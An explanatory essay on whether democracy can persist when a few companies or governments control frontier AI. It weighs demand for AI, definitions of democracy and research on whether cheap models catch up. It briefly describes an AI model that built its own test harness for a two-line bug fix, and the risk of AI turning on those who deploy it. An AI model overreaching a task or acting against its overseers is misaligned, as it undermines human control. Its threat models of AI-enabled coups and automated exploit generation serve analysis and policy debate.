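# Can democracy persist when a few actors control the most powerful AI?

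## What exactly is the worry, and what would it mean for democracy to persist?

The worry is about a possible future in which most people use cheap AI that is good enough for their needs, while a few companies and governments run far more capable systems. The leaders of those organisations might then decide matters that voters and parliaments now decide, and citizens might lack the means, or the interest, to stop them.

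Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones. These systems are built on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train a network by feeding it huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting these numbers to reduce its errors. Training a model and later running it to answer questions or carry out tasks both use compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. More compute at either stage tends to bring better results, so a ministry that runs a million copies of a model for a week gets far more from it than a person who asks it one question.

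An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and sells access, which it can limit or withdraw.

### The argument in six premises

The worry starts from a difference between two kinds of goal. A satiable goal is one that a person can meet in full, after which more AI capability adds almost nothing. For example, someone who wants a letter translated has no use for a better translator once the translation is correct. An open-ended goal is one where more capability always helps. An army that wants to out-plan a rival has this kind of goal, because the rival keeps improving too. If most people have satiable goals and a few powerful actors have open-ended ones, the result could be a two-tier world, where most people use cheap AI that is good enough for their needs and a few actors use far more powerful AI.

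1. Most people's goals for AI are satiable.
2. Some powerful actors, such as governments, armies and large companies, have open-ended goals.
3. The best AI stays ahead of cheap AI in the things those actors value.
4. Few actors control the best AI.
5. The lead gives those actors political power.
6. Citizens lose the leverage or the attention they would need to check that power. Leverage here means their ability to impose costs on rulers by withholding work, taxes, military service or obedience.

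This reconstruction combines parts from several literatures. The closest existing statement is *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It includes an invented scenario in which a company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029 and the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. By 2032, only people with connections to the council or the big AI companies have the most advanced tools, and most citizens use limited consumer versions. This two-tier world results from restricted access rather than contentment, and the scenario does not rely on premise 1.

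So the argument doesn't need premise 1. Even if ordinary users want ever better AI, high prices or security rules could still keep the best systems from them. Satiable goals would explain how the gap could open even if nobody forbids the public from using those systems, and why the public might not mind. The argument also works with a weaker version of premise 2. A ministry that wants only a limited level of AI capability still gains from a lead as long as that level is higher than cheap models can reach.

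The argument depends more heavily on its middle premises. If cheap models match the best ones in the capabilities that armies and large firms value, there is no lead to exploit. If many rivals hold the best models, they may restrain one another. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, accepts that widely shared capabilities may have this effect, but adds that having several equally capable companies would not remove the danger, since an executive or a senior official could still exploit their own position. If a lead in AI does not turn into political power, premises 1 to 4 describe only an unequal market.

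Half of premise 6, that citizens lose leverage, holds even if every one of those links fails. If everyone had the same AI, a government could still use it in place of clerks and soldiers, and draw its revenue from automated firms instead of wage earners. Citizens would then lose leverage even though nobody had a lead. This is a second argument that depends on automation rather than on a lead, so evidence that cheap models are catching up does not refute it.

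80,000 Hours also lists reasons why power might stay distributed. If AI speeds up AI research only weakly, laggards would be able to catch up, which counts against premise 3. If spending shifts from training models to running them, more companies could reach the frontier, which counts against premise 4. Voters, courts and the press will try to keep the power they have, and would-be usurpers may hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them; both points bear on premises 5 and 6. The article calls extreme concentration "far from guaranteed" but still ranks it among the most pressing problems in the world, as much because of how bad and lasting the outcome would be as because of how likely it is.

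### Extreme power concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call power concentration extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire such power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This definition excludes a company with an enormous lead that leaves everyone else's rights and choices alone, as well as a repressive government that its people can still bring down.

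80,000 Hours sets a still higher threshold, which is met only when a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Even a successful coup in a very powerful country would not meet it, because no single government makes all those decisions today. A country can therefore lose its democracy long before the threshold is met, and that loss would matter to its citizens whether or not other countries lost theirs.

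### Three levels of democracy

The most modest standard for democracy is that a country holds competitive elections that incumbents can lose. The political scientist Adam Przeworski is its best-known defender. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* ranks his dictum that "democracy is a system in which parties lose elections" among the most important ideas in political science. In his 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski uses a simple model to argue that democracy in this sense is worth having because it lets people settle conflicts without killing each other.

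Let *x* be the share of the spoils that the winner of an election takes, more than half but less than everything, and let *e* be the incumbent's chance of winning next time. *V* is the present value of carrying on under democracy after this round. Then the winner expects

D(winner) = x + V(winner; e, x)

and the loser expects

D(loser) = (1 − x) + V(loser; 1 − e, x).

Each side compares *D* with *R*, what it could expect from a violent conflict. Democracy holds when *D* is greater than *R* for both. The loser waits for another chance, and the winner holds the next election because cancelling it would provoke a fight that would leave the winner worse off. The model doesn't require anyone to believe in democracy, only that both sides expect less from fighting than from elections. An AI lead that gave a military advantage would raise *R* for whoever held it.

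Przeworski comes close to this point. He suggests that votes indicate who would win a war, because if people are equally strong, the side with more voters would probably win. Once war becomes professional and technical, military strength no longer depends on numbers, so votes stop indicating who would win, although they still show who would resist and over what. This supports premises 5 and 6 only up to a point, because rich democracies have long had professional armies and have survived. In the data Przeworski used, no democracy had fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055, in 1985 dollars. Either wealth protects democracy in some other way, or the people in those armies have mattered more than their weapons. If the people have mattered more, replacing them with machines would test democracy in a new way.

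In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (2015) sets a wider standard. He lists six institutions that a democratic country needs: elected officials; free, fair and frequent elections; freedom of expression; alternative sources of information; the freedom to form independent associations; and inclusive citizenship, which means that nearly all adults have these rights. Przeworski's standard is closer to this than it looks, because Przeworski (2024) agrees in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* that real elections depend on civil and political rights, neutral electoral machinery and the rule of law. But Dahl goes further on information, requiring that independent sources actually exist, outside the control of the government or any other single political group trying to shape opinion. A company whose models supplied most people's news and advice could breach that condition without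 interfering in elections.

The most demanding standard is effective public control of major decisions. It draws on Dahl's criterion that citizens should control the agenda, which he gives as a reason for five of his six institutions. Officials should not be able to choose which issues to decide, and then decide them, regardless of what citizens want. A state that keeps its elections but fails this standard is a hollowed-out democracy, where elections no longer determine the important decisions.

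The Apex scenario shows how much the answer depends on the definition of democracy. Nobody cancels an election, but when the president proposes to block a merger that would put 60% of the country's AI compute under one company, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal is quietly dropped. Democracy persists in this scenario if elections are the only test, but it fails Dahl's standard, because by 2035 all the major channels of information run through systems that two companies control, and the public no longer controls major decisions. The definition also matters in disputes about the present. In the European Center for Populism Studies' interview *Professor Przeworski*, Przeworski denies that there is a worldwide crisis of democracy, which is much easier to conclude if democracy requires only that voters can remove their government.

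Przeworski's objection to richer standards is that the more values people attach to democracy, the less of it they will find, and that they will disagree about which values belong. This objection is strong against definitions that include economic equality or good policy, but weaker against public control, which specifies who decides but not what they decide. A completely hollowed-out democracy may fail even his own standard. He quotes with approval the philosopher Norberto Bobbio, for whom elections confer "supreme power", which an elected government lacks if it cannot overrule a company.

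Only the demanding standard captures the worry, though it is also the hardest to apply. Dahl warns that every actual democracy has fallen short of the ideal, so the fair comparison is with today's democracies. A practical test is whether an elected majority could still reverse a major decision about war, taxes or AI itself.

### Who the controllers might be

"A few actors" can mean company leaders, heads of government, or the two acting together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats corporate and state concentration as different patterns with similar outcomes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) names a single country, a single company and a single person as possible end points. These cases threaten democracy in different ways, even though their outcomes may be similar.

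Company leaders do not need public office to gain power. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, ranks AI companies as a risk just behind authoritarian governments. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he points to their data centres, their expertise and their daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. The Decoder notes that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and Amodei himself writes that some or all of the risks he describes may never materialise. Still, he is describing his own industry, and the facts he lists are not in dispute. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' internal use of AI, adds that companies may acquire abilities that only states once had, such as advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states have.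 Company leaders could leave elections alone but reduce how much those elections decide.

A head of government already commands the army and the police, and needs only AI that obeys. Stead and Hobbs argue that such leaders have been held back by their dependence on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them. Company leaders have similarly depended on boards and executives. Loyal AI could free both kinds of leader from this dependence, but a head of government freed from it can attack elections directly. Amodei's concern that autonomous weapons in democracies could leave too few "fingers on the button" is of this kind.

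When the two act together, each loses its most obvious opponent. The company holds three of the nine seats on the Apex council, and its systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. Officials who should supervise the company depend on it for their information. Remedies aimed at one can also strengthen the other. 80,000 Hours points out that more government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power but might make it easier for an official.

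### Sudden seizure and slow erosion

Power could change hands in a week or over decades. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power illegitimately and relies on AI instead of human supporters. Slow erosion can happen without anyone planning it, as governments come to depend less on their citizens, fewer people control wealth and information, and each election decides less. 80,000 Hours expects the two to reinforce each other, with concentrated wealth making a seizure easier, or a seizure in one institution making it easier to amass wealth and control information.

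A lead in AI can open at one speed and affect politics at another. Stead and Hobbs distinguish leads that open gradually, rapidly, or all at once through hacking or the seizure of a system. A lead built over ten years could end in an overnight coup, and one that opened in months could affect politics slowly, through contracts and advice.

A coup is easy to recognise and fails even the most modest standard of democracy. Erosion is harder to recognise, for reasons unrelated to AI. Przeworski gives the example of Silvio Berlusconi in Italy and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey, who each made it easier for citizens abroad to vote. Both presented the change as an extension of rights and hoped to gain votes from it, but only Erdoğan did. A government that lets a company's models draft its laws and forecast their effects could just as honestly say that this saves time and money.

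## Do powerful actors need more AI than most people do?

The first two premises, that most people have satiable goals for AI and that some powerful actors have open-ended ones, resemble an old distinction in economics. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only when meeting them would put them above others. Hunger is an absolute need, and wanting the biggest house in the street is a relative one. Keynes expected economic growth to satisfy absolute needs, but he thought relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living.

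Keynes predicted that within a century people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off, and that a fifteen-hour working week might be enough. Incomes in rich countries have grown roughly as he expected, but working hours have fallen much less. Competition for status could explain part of this. *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (2019), a Columbia University text that borrows Keynes's title, points to growing spending on health care as another part of the explanation. Health care is hardly a relative need, since a cancer patient wants to recover whatever treatment the neighbours get. An absolute need can therefore stay unmet for generations if nobody knows how to meet it, which weakens the case for premise 1.

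The economist Fred Hirsch developed the related idea of positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). The value of a positional good depends on how much of it other people have. A university degree, for example, helps its holder get a job partly because other applicants lack one. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. His idea fits AI better than Keynes's because it doesn't require anyone to enjoy being ahead of others. An army can want better AI than its rival to avoid losing a war, without any need to feel superior. *Economic Possibilities for the Grandchildren of John Maynard Keynes* models an economy in which insatiable needs can sustain growth, but typically the "wrong kind" of growth. Spending on AI only to keep pace with a rival could be an example.

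### What extra capability is worth

One person wants AI to prepare a correct tax return. Another wants it to find a flaw in a widely used program before a rival finds the flaw and uses it to break in. Some invented numbers illustrate how these goals differ. Suppose that an AI with a capability of 1 gets 10% of tax returns wrong, and that each doubling of capability halves this error rate. Suppose also that the second user's chance of finding the flaw first is their share of the two sides' combined capability, *c*/(*c* + *r*), where *c* is their own AI's capability and *r* is the rival's.

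| Capability | Tax return is correct | Searcher with this capability beats a rival at 1 | Searcher at 1 beats a rival with this capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | 98.8% | 89% | 11% |
| 16 | 99.4% | 94% | 6% |

The taxpayer gains less than one percentage point by moving from 8 to 16, and loses nothing by keeping the old system while other people upgrade. The searcher's gains also shrink if the rival stays at 1, with the move from 8 to 16 adding only about five points. But if the searcher stays at 1 while the rival moves to 16, the searcher's chance falls from 50% to 6%.

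A goal that is open-ended only because of a rival can stop being open-ended. If both searchers agreed to stop upgrading, each would keep the same odds and spend less. If programmers could prove that the program had no flaws of a certain kind, the searchers would have no reason to compete to find them.

### How people use AI now

Most people's use of AI looks more like completing everyday tasks than competing with others. In a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 42% of adults used them to find information and 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work. Smaller shares used them for entertainment (25%), images or videos (24%) and medical advice (20%), according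 to Good Morning America.

Few ChatGPT users pay for it. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, from July 2026, reports that OpenAI counted more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or about one in eighteen. *'A new renaissance of creativity'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September. More than 35 million people a week, about 3% as many as used ChatGPT, were building things with Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for more demanding jobs.

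These figures are consistent with premise 1 but don't prove it. People may use AI lightly because they are satisfied, because better AI costs too much, or because they don't know what it could do for them. Axios compares the situation with electricity in 1930, when nearly 90% of urban American homes had it but only about 10% of farms did. Utilities saw little profit in wiring remote farms, so low use there didn't show that farmers were satisfied without electricity. It took years of federal loans to close the gap.

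Pew asked the half of adults who never use chatbots why they don't, and the answers help a little to separate these explanations. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten named lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third named not knowing how. Only 5% thought it highly likely they would start within a year. This suggests many non-users do not feel they are missing anything, though people often can't judge the value of a tool they have never tried.

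Some individuals clearly want much more AI than most people do. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan for nearly three weeks. In *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*, Keverenge (2026) attributes the pause to unprecedented demand for the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then added a $500-a-month plan, the most expensive in its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The extra money buys speed and a larger allowance. Monitor, a Slovenian technology magazine, expects the speed to help programmers most (*ChatGPT bo stal do 500 dolarjev na mesec*).

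### What a heavy user spends

OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than any of these plans would suggest. They delegate much of their work to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

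Monitor notes that ChatGPT Plus, the cheaper consumer plan, costs a tenth of the price of the $200 plan, which is $20 a month. One day of the median researcher's use costs as much as ten years of Plus, or almost five months of the $500 plan. Over twenty working days, the researcher's use costs $48,000, or 96 times the monthly price of the $500 plan.

This comparison exaggerates the gap. The $2,400 is what an outside customer would pay at list prices, and running the agents probably costs OpenAI less. A subscription may also include more use than the same money would buy at list prices. The comparison also sets the researchers' use at work against many subscribers' use at home. But even if the researchers' figure were ten times too high, their use would still be worth more than nine times the price of the most expensive consumer plan.

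Much of the difference is in how much AI people use. The Rundown AI reports that each OpenAI researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, and that more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents working at once. So a subscriber could have the same model as an OpenAI researcher and still have much less AI working for them.

Heavy spending alone doesn't show that a goal is open-ended. OpenAI's researchers might spend less once agents could do everything they wanted. The agents weren't there yet in October, when they completed only 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. So far there is little sign of demand levelling off, as the researchers' use of agents has been doubling roughly every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly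 every month*). Competition is a better reason to expect the demand to last. At Anthropic, a rival company, the AI model Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If OpenAI's researchers kept their use at today's level, they would risk falling behind rivals who increased theirs.

### The case that AI will soon be good enough

The computer scientist Michael Black thinks most demand for better AI will fade. On the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that human-level AI is enough for most work, because humans with limited intelligence do that work today. He compares AI with personal computers. In the 1990s, new software kept making old machines feel slow, so buyers wanted the latest Intel chip. Then chips became fast enough for people who mostly browsed the web, watched videos and read email, and the pressure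 to upgrade faded. Black expects "commodity AI" to meet most needs in the same way, and more of the computing to move to phones and laptops. He also expects companies to keep training specialised and superintelligent models.

Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, thinks AI might level off as airliners did, a comparison he takes from a talk by the writer Maciej Cegłowski. In the 1960s many people expected airliners to keep getting faster, and Boeing's main project was a supersonic one. But halving the time of an Atlantic flight was not worth the cost, and airliners today still look much like the Boeing 747. Raffel notes that the cost of training a leading model rises about fivefold a year, while someone who wants a taco recipe has no use for a model that can solve famous mathematical problems. He also cites a case where Anthropic's model Fable, asked to fix a simple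 display bug, built its own system for running the program and taking screenshots before changing two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done this better.

Both comparisons fit the two-tier world fairly well. Passengers did not get supersonic travel, but air forces bought supersonic fighters because a slow fighter could lose to a faster one. Air forces kept competing, but eventually less on speed and more on other qualities. The F-35 has a lower top speed than the F-4 Phantom of the 1960s, and its designers focused on stealth and sensors. Similarly, home computers became good enough, yet Black notes that demand for the latest AI chips seems insatiable.

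Black's argument is weakest for jobs in which people compete against each other. A human-level lawyer or salesperson has been good enough because the competitors were human too. Once one side of a lawsuit has something better, the other side needs more than human-level ability. Modest AI can still be effective in some contests. Raffel mentions a recent AI-driven computer worm that apparently relies on a rather mediocre model inside sophisticated software.

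OpenAI's *The work now within reach* contains another objection, which is that better AI makes more work worth doing. A business can fix a process that once required too much specialist time, or enter a market it could not previously serve at a profit. OpenAI sells AI and so has an interest in this being true, but health care shows that the point is plausible. If AI could find new treatments, people would want them even if they were satisfied with their chatbots. But they would not need to run the AI themselves, because a drug company would run it and sell them the treatments. People's open-ended needs can therefore increase large organisations' demand for the best AI.

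### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a working paper for the Brookings Institution, give a more formal reason why extra AI might stop helping. They divide the economy into a physical sector, which needs machines or people on the spot, and an intelligence sector, whose work people or AI can do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. If *P* is the output of the physical sector and *I* that of the intelligence sector, a simple version of the formula for total output is

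Y = [αP^ρ + (1 − α)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the physical sector, and ρ sets how easily one kind of output can replace the other. Kording and Marinescu assume that ρ is negative, which makes the two kinds of output complements. A meal, for example, takes both a cook and a recipe, and better recipes cannot make up for having no cook.

This assumption means that output levels off as intelligence increases. When ρ is negative, *I*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *I* grows, so *Y* approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ)*P*. For example, with α = ½, ρ = −1 and *P* = 1, the ceiling is 2. Raising *I* from 1 to 9 increases output from 1 to 1.8, but raising it from 9 to 99 increases output only to 1.98. If ρ were positive, so that intelligence could replace physical work fairly easily, there would be no ceiling.

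In the paper's baseline simulation, wages first rise as AI automates intelligence work, then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout this automation and level off some time after it is complete.

The result is only as reliable as the value of ρ, which Kording and Marinescu take from research on how factories trade off labour and capital, not from measurements of AI. They support it with evidence from the computing boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth, and a 2024 survey in which Americans who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their working time. The survey predates agents that can work for hours, so we can learn little from it about their effects. They also note a possible exception. Research productivity has fallen in many fields, but patents in computers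 and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s, so returns may hold up better when intelligence is used to make more intelligence, as AI companies are doing.

Even if the model is right about the economy as a whole, powerful actors may still want more AI, because the formula doesn't account for competition with rivals. In the example above, eleven times as much intelligence adds only 10% to output, but a 10% advantage could decide a battle or an auction.

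The ceiling also rises with physical resources. If the same formula applied to a single organisation with *P* = 1,000, raising *I* from 9 to 99 would increase its output about tenfold, instead of by 10%. A government with a million vehicles, buildings and employees to direct has more use for intelligence than a household, even when nobody competes with it. An insurer that handles ten million simple claims also needs a lot of AI, although each claim is a satiable task.

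### Ordinary people's contests

Ordinary people also have open-ended goals. A tenant who sues for a deposit wants a better argument than the landlord's. If all the applicants for a job use AI to polish their letters, each needs a better letter to stand out. Students compete for university places in much the way Hirsch described. A pensioner targeted by voice-cloning fraudsters needs protection that keeps up with their tools. Even a tax return can become a contest if the taxpayer wants the lowest defensible bill and the tax authority uses AI to challenge it.

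People in these contests may still buy less AI than a government or company would, because less is at stake. In a standard economic model of contests, each of two rivals picks its spending *x* to get the largest value of

V × x/(x + y) − x

where *V* is the value of the prize and *y* is the other side's spending. The model assumes that each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. When the two sides are equal, each does best by spending *V*/4. Two people in dispute over $4,000 would each spend $1,000, and two companies in dispute over a market worth $4 billion would each spend $1 billion. The people and the companies have the same kind of goal, but the companies spend a million times as much on it.

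Contests between a person and an organisation are more worrying. An insurer that refuses a patient's claim may face thousands of similar claims and can spread the cost of a better AI system over all of them, while the patient would have to pay for one to use in a single case. Better consumer AI would help the patient, but perhaps not enough if the insurer's AI improves too.

Rules can limit such contests. Schools can hold exams without devices, small-claims courts can decide simple disputes cheaply, and banks can screen all their customers' payments for fraud. These measures either reduce the advantage of better AI or let an institution compete on behalf of people who could not afford to compete alone. People then depend on those institutions to use good AI on their side.

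### Powerful actors' limited aims

Governments and large companies have many satiable goals as well. A passport office needs to issue correct passports, and a pensions department needs to make correct payments on time. Military goals can also have limits. A state that only wants to deter an attack needs enough force that attacking it isn't worthwhile, and does not have to match its rival weapon for weapon. The amount it needs can still change, for instance if the rival's AI gets better at finding hidden missiles.

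A ruler who just wants to stay in power may also need only a limited amount of AI. If the opposition's tools improve slowly, a certain level of surveillance could be enough to break up every protest, and more capable AI would add little.

Other goals are open-ended even without a rival. Keynes expected some people with "intense, unsatisfied purposiveness" to keep pursuing wealth after everyone's needs had been met. An executive or president with this temperament might always want more AI for what it could bring later. Keynes thought society would stop applauding such people, but he said less about how it would keep them from gaining power.

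Demand for the best AI therefore depends more on the kind of goal than on the kind of person. Individuals and governments both have goals that cheap AI can meet, and both have contests in which the better AI wins. Governments, armies and large companies have more at stake in those contests and more resources for AI to direct, so they can justify paying for far more of it. Premise 2 holds in this form. Premise 1 holds only as a claim that most people will not buy the best AI for most of what they do, which does not mean that they are content. For example, a patient who loses a claim because the insurer had better AI has a reason to care who controls it.

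## Will cheap models catch up with the best ones?

Premise 3 is that the best AI stays ahead of cheap AI in the things powerful actors value. To test it, researchers have compared a developer that spends more on compute every year with one that can't. They know fairly well how AI models improve with compute, so they can calculate how the gap between the two developers' models changes, but the result depends on how they measure performance.

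### Why the gap in errors shrinks

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a developer with a small fixed budget will eventually come close to the best models. They measure a language model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. In experiments, loss falls in a regular way as compute grows:

L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

Here *C* is effective compute, which is adjusted for better chips and algorithms that make each dollar go further. *L₀* is the lowest loss any model can reach, which is above zero because human writing is partly unpredictable. *A* and α are constants from experiments. With α at about 0.155, ten times the compute reduces the loss above *L₀* by only 30%, and halving that part of the loss takes roughly ninety times the compute.

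A developer with a fixed budget still improves because other people keep improving chips and algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar and better algorithms make the same amount of computing 2.8 times as effective. Together these gains raise the effective compute of a fixed budget almost fourfold a year. The frontier developer gets the same gains and also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year, so its effective compute grows fourteenfold a year.

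If both start with the same effective compute *C₀*, the gap in loss after *t* years is

A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

The gap grows at first because the frontier's loss falls faster. But both terms approach zero, so the gap must eventually shrink. With these numbers, it is widest a little over three years after the time when the fixed budget was enough to train the best model in the world. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, the gap is widest after about ten years.

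People who only want to run a model could catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the size of the model a fixed budget can run grows about ninefold each year, and that a model ten times as large corresponds to about a hundred times as much training compute. These gains end once the user can afford to run the best model, and they depend on someone selling or publishing such models. Prices up to 2025 fit this prediction. On a test of exam-style questions, models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) came much closer to the best models. Models with a fixed number of parameters did not clearly catch up, and may have fallen further behind.

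The argument works best for models that learn to imitate human text, because that target is fixed. Developers now also train models by having them practise tasks and rewarding success, or by giving them text written by AI. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model covers these methods, since an AI that practises can learn things that are in no human text.

### Meek and mighty measures

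The three researchers returned to the question with two colleagues in a more general paper. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, let *P*(*C*) stand for any measure of performance that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute rises. One developer's compute grows by a factor *a* each year, and the other's by a larger factor *b*. They call a measure "meek" if

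P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every starting point and every such pair of growth rates. On a meek measure the small developer always catches up in the end. They call a measure "mighty" if the gap never closes.

Cheap models eventually catch up with the best ones on any measure that has a ceiling, such as the percentage of tasks done correctly, which can't exceed 100. Both keep improving until they level off at the same score, which may be below 100% if some tasks are impossible.

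If a measure is unbounded, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This result needs one mild condition, that the slope of *P* against log log *C* eventually only rises or only falls. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are *t* log *b* + log *C₀* and *t* log *a* + log *C₀*, and the difference between them grows every year. When we take the logarithm again, the difference approaches a constant, log(log *b* / log *a*). If a measure grew exactly like log log *C*, the leader's lead would therefore approach that constant and never close.

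Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log *C*. With natural logarithms, raising compute from 10^20 to 10^40 operations raises log log *C* only from 3.8 to 4.5. A measure that rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute grows much faster, so it is mighty.

Whether cheap models catch up with the best ones at a skill can depend on how that skill is measured. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. The first checks the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch. The second wants to hand over the longest task that the AI can finish reliably. As models improve, the first engineer sees a shrinking difference between the best model and a cheap one, while the second always gains from having the best.

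### A worked example

To illustrate how far the two measures can diverge, suppose that two developers start with models that get 10% of steps wrong, and that this error rate falls as a power of effective compute, with an exponent of 0.154. Shared progress in chips and algorithms quadruples each developer's effective compute every year. The frontier developer also triples its spending every year, so its effective compute grows twelvefold each year.

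Suppose also that a task fails if any of its steps fails. A model with a per-step error rate of ε then completes half of the tasks that are log(0.5)/log(1 − ε) steps long.

| Year | Error, fixed budget | Error, frontier | Gap in points | Steps, fixed budget | Steps, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 6.52% | 4.65% | 1.87 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 3.44% | 1.48% | 1.96 | 20 | 47 |
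| 10 | 1.18% | 0.22% | 0.96 | 58 | 318 |
| 20 | 0.14% | 0.005% | 0.135 | 495 | 14,600 |

The gap in error rates between the frontier developer's model and the fixed-budget developer's model peaks at just over two percentage points after about three and a half years. After ten years it is below one point, although the frontier developer has 59,000 times as much effective compute. But the frontier model can by then handle tasks more than five times as long as the other model can, and after twenty years about thirty times as long. The fixed-budget developer also falls further behind in time, needing almost 18 years to reach the level that the frontier reached in ten.

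The example probably exaggerates the frontier's advantage, because real AI agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes. A manager could also split a 318-step task into six parts and check each one. The cheap model in year ten would get about half of the parts right on its first try and could redo the rest. For work that people can divide and check, the better model mainly saves time and supervision. This approach is harder to use in a cyberattack, where one mistake may alert the defenders.

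### Why contests are different

The theorem is about measures that depend on one developer's compute, so it doesn't apply to the outcome of a contest, which depends on both sides' compute. Suppose a ministry always gives a contract to the company whose model makes the fewest errors. In year twenty of the example the gap is 0.135 percentage points, and the leader still wins every contract. Fogelson and colleagues also point out that the leader in a winner-takes-all competition can keep winning by a margin that shrinks towards zero.

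A shrinking margin matters less when luck or imprecise testing affects the result. If the ministry tested each model on only a hundred steps, both models in year twenty would get a perfect score about 87% of the time, and in those cases the ministry would have to choose on price.

Luck helps the weaker side less when the two sides compete directly. Researchers who study board games often assume, as in the earlier software flaw example, that each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength. Fogelson and colleagues report that strength in games such as Hex and Connect Four rises as a power of training compute. If strength in the worked example were inversely proportional to the error rate, the frontier model would beat the fixed-budget model 84% of the time after ten years and 97% after twenty, even though the gap between their error rates would be shrinking.

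In some contests, extra compute eventually stops helping. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, and Gundlach and colleagues note that returns may diminish in other games as players approach perfect play. But nobody knows what perfect play would be in a war or an election campaign, and it would probably change with each new weapon or tactic.

A weaker model can also be strong enough to beat a particular opponent. A cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so a better chess engine gives no further advantage against humans. Some dangerous abilities may similarly have a threshold beyond which a better model adds little. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000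 per attack. An attacker who needs only one working attack has little use for a better model, but one who wants to attack thousands of targets or adapt as defenders respond may still benefit from one.

### Secret algorithms and long delays

Both papers assume that better algorithms reach everyone. But a frontier company could keep its discoveries secret, or make discoveries that only work with its own data and hardware. Fogelson and colleagues reply that the gap on a meek measure still closes eventually, as long as shared progress doesn't stop entirely.

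Catching up could take decades, though. If every new algorithm in the worked example stayed secret, the fixed-budget developer would gain only from better chips, at 1.4 times a year. After ten years its error rate would be almost 6%, and the gap would be 5.7 points instead of 0.96. The gap would not fall to one point until about year 44. This is an extreme case, but it shows that catching up in the long run can be little comfort to people who live through the decades before it. Fogelson and colleagues also warn that there could be a substantial period in which even a meek measure looks mighty.

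Some progress also helps large developers more than small ones, even when nobody keeps it secret. Some of the same researchers found earlier that many algorithmic improvements save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. In the model, this has the same effect as faster growth in spending at the frontier.

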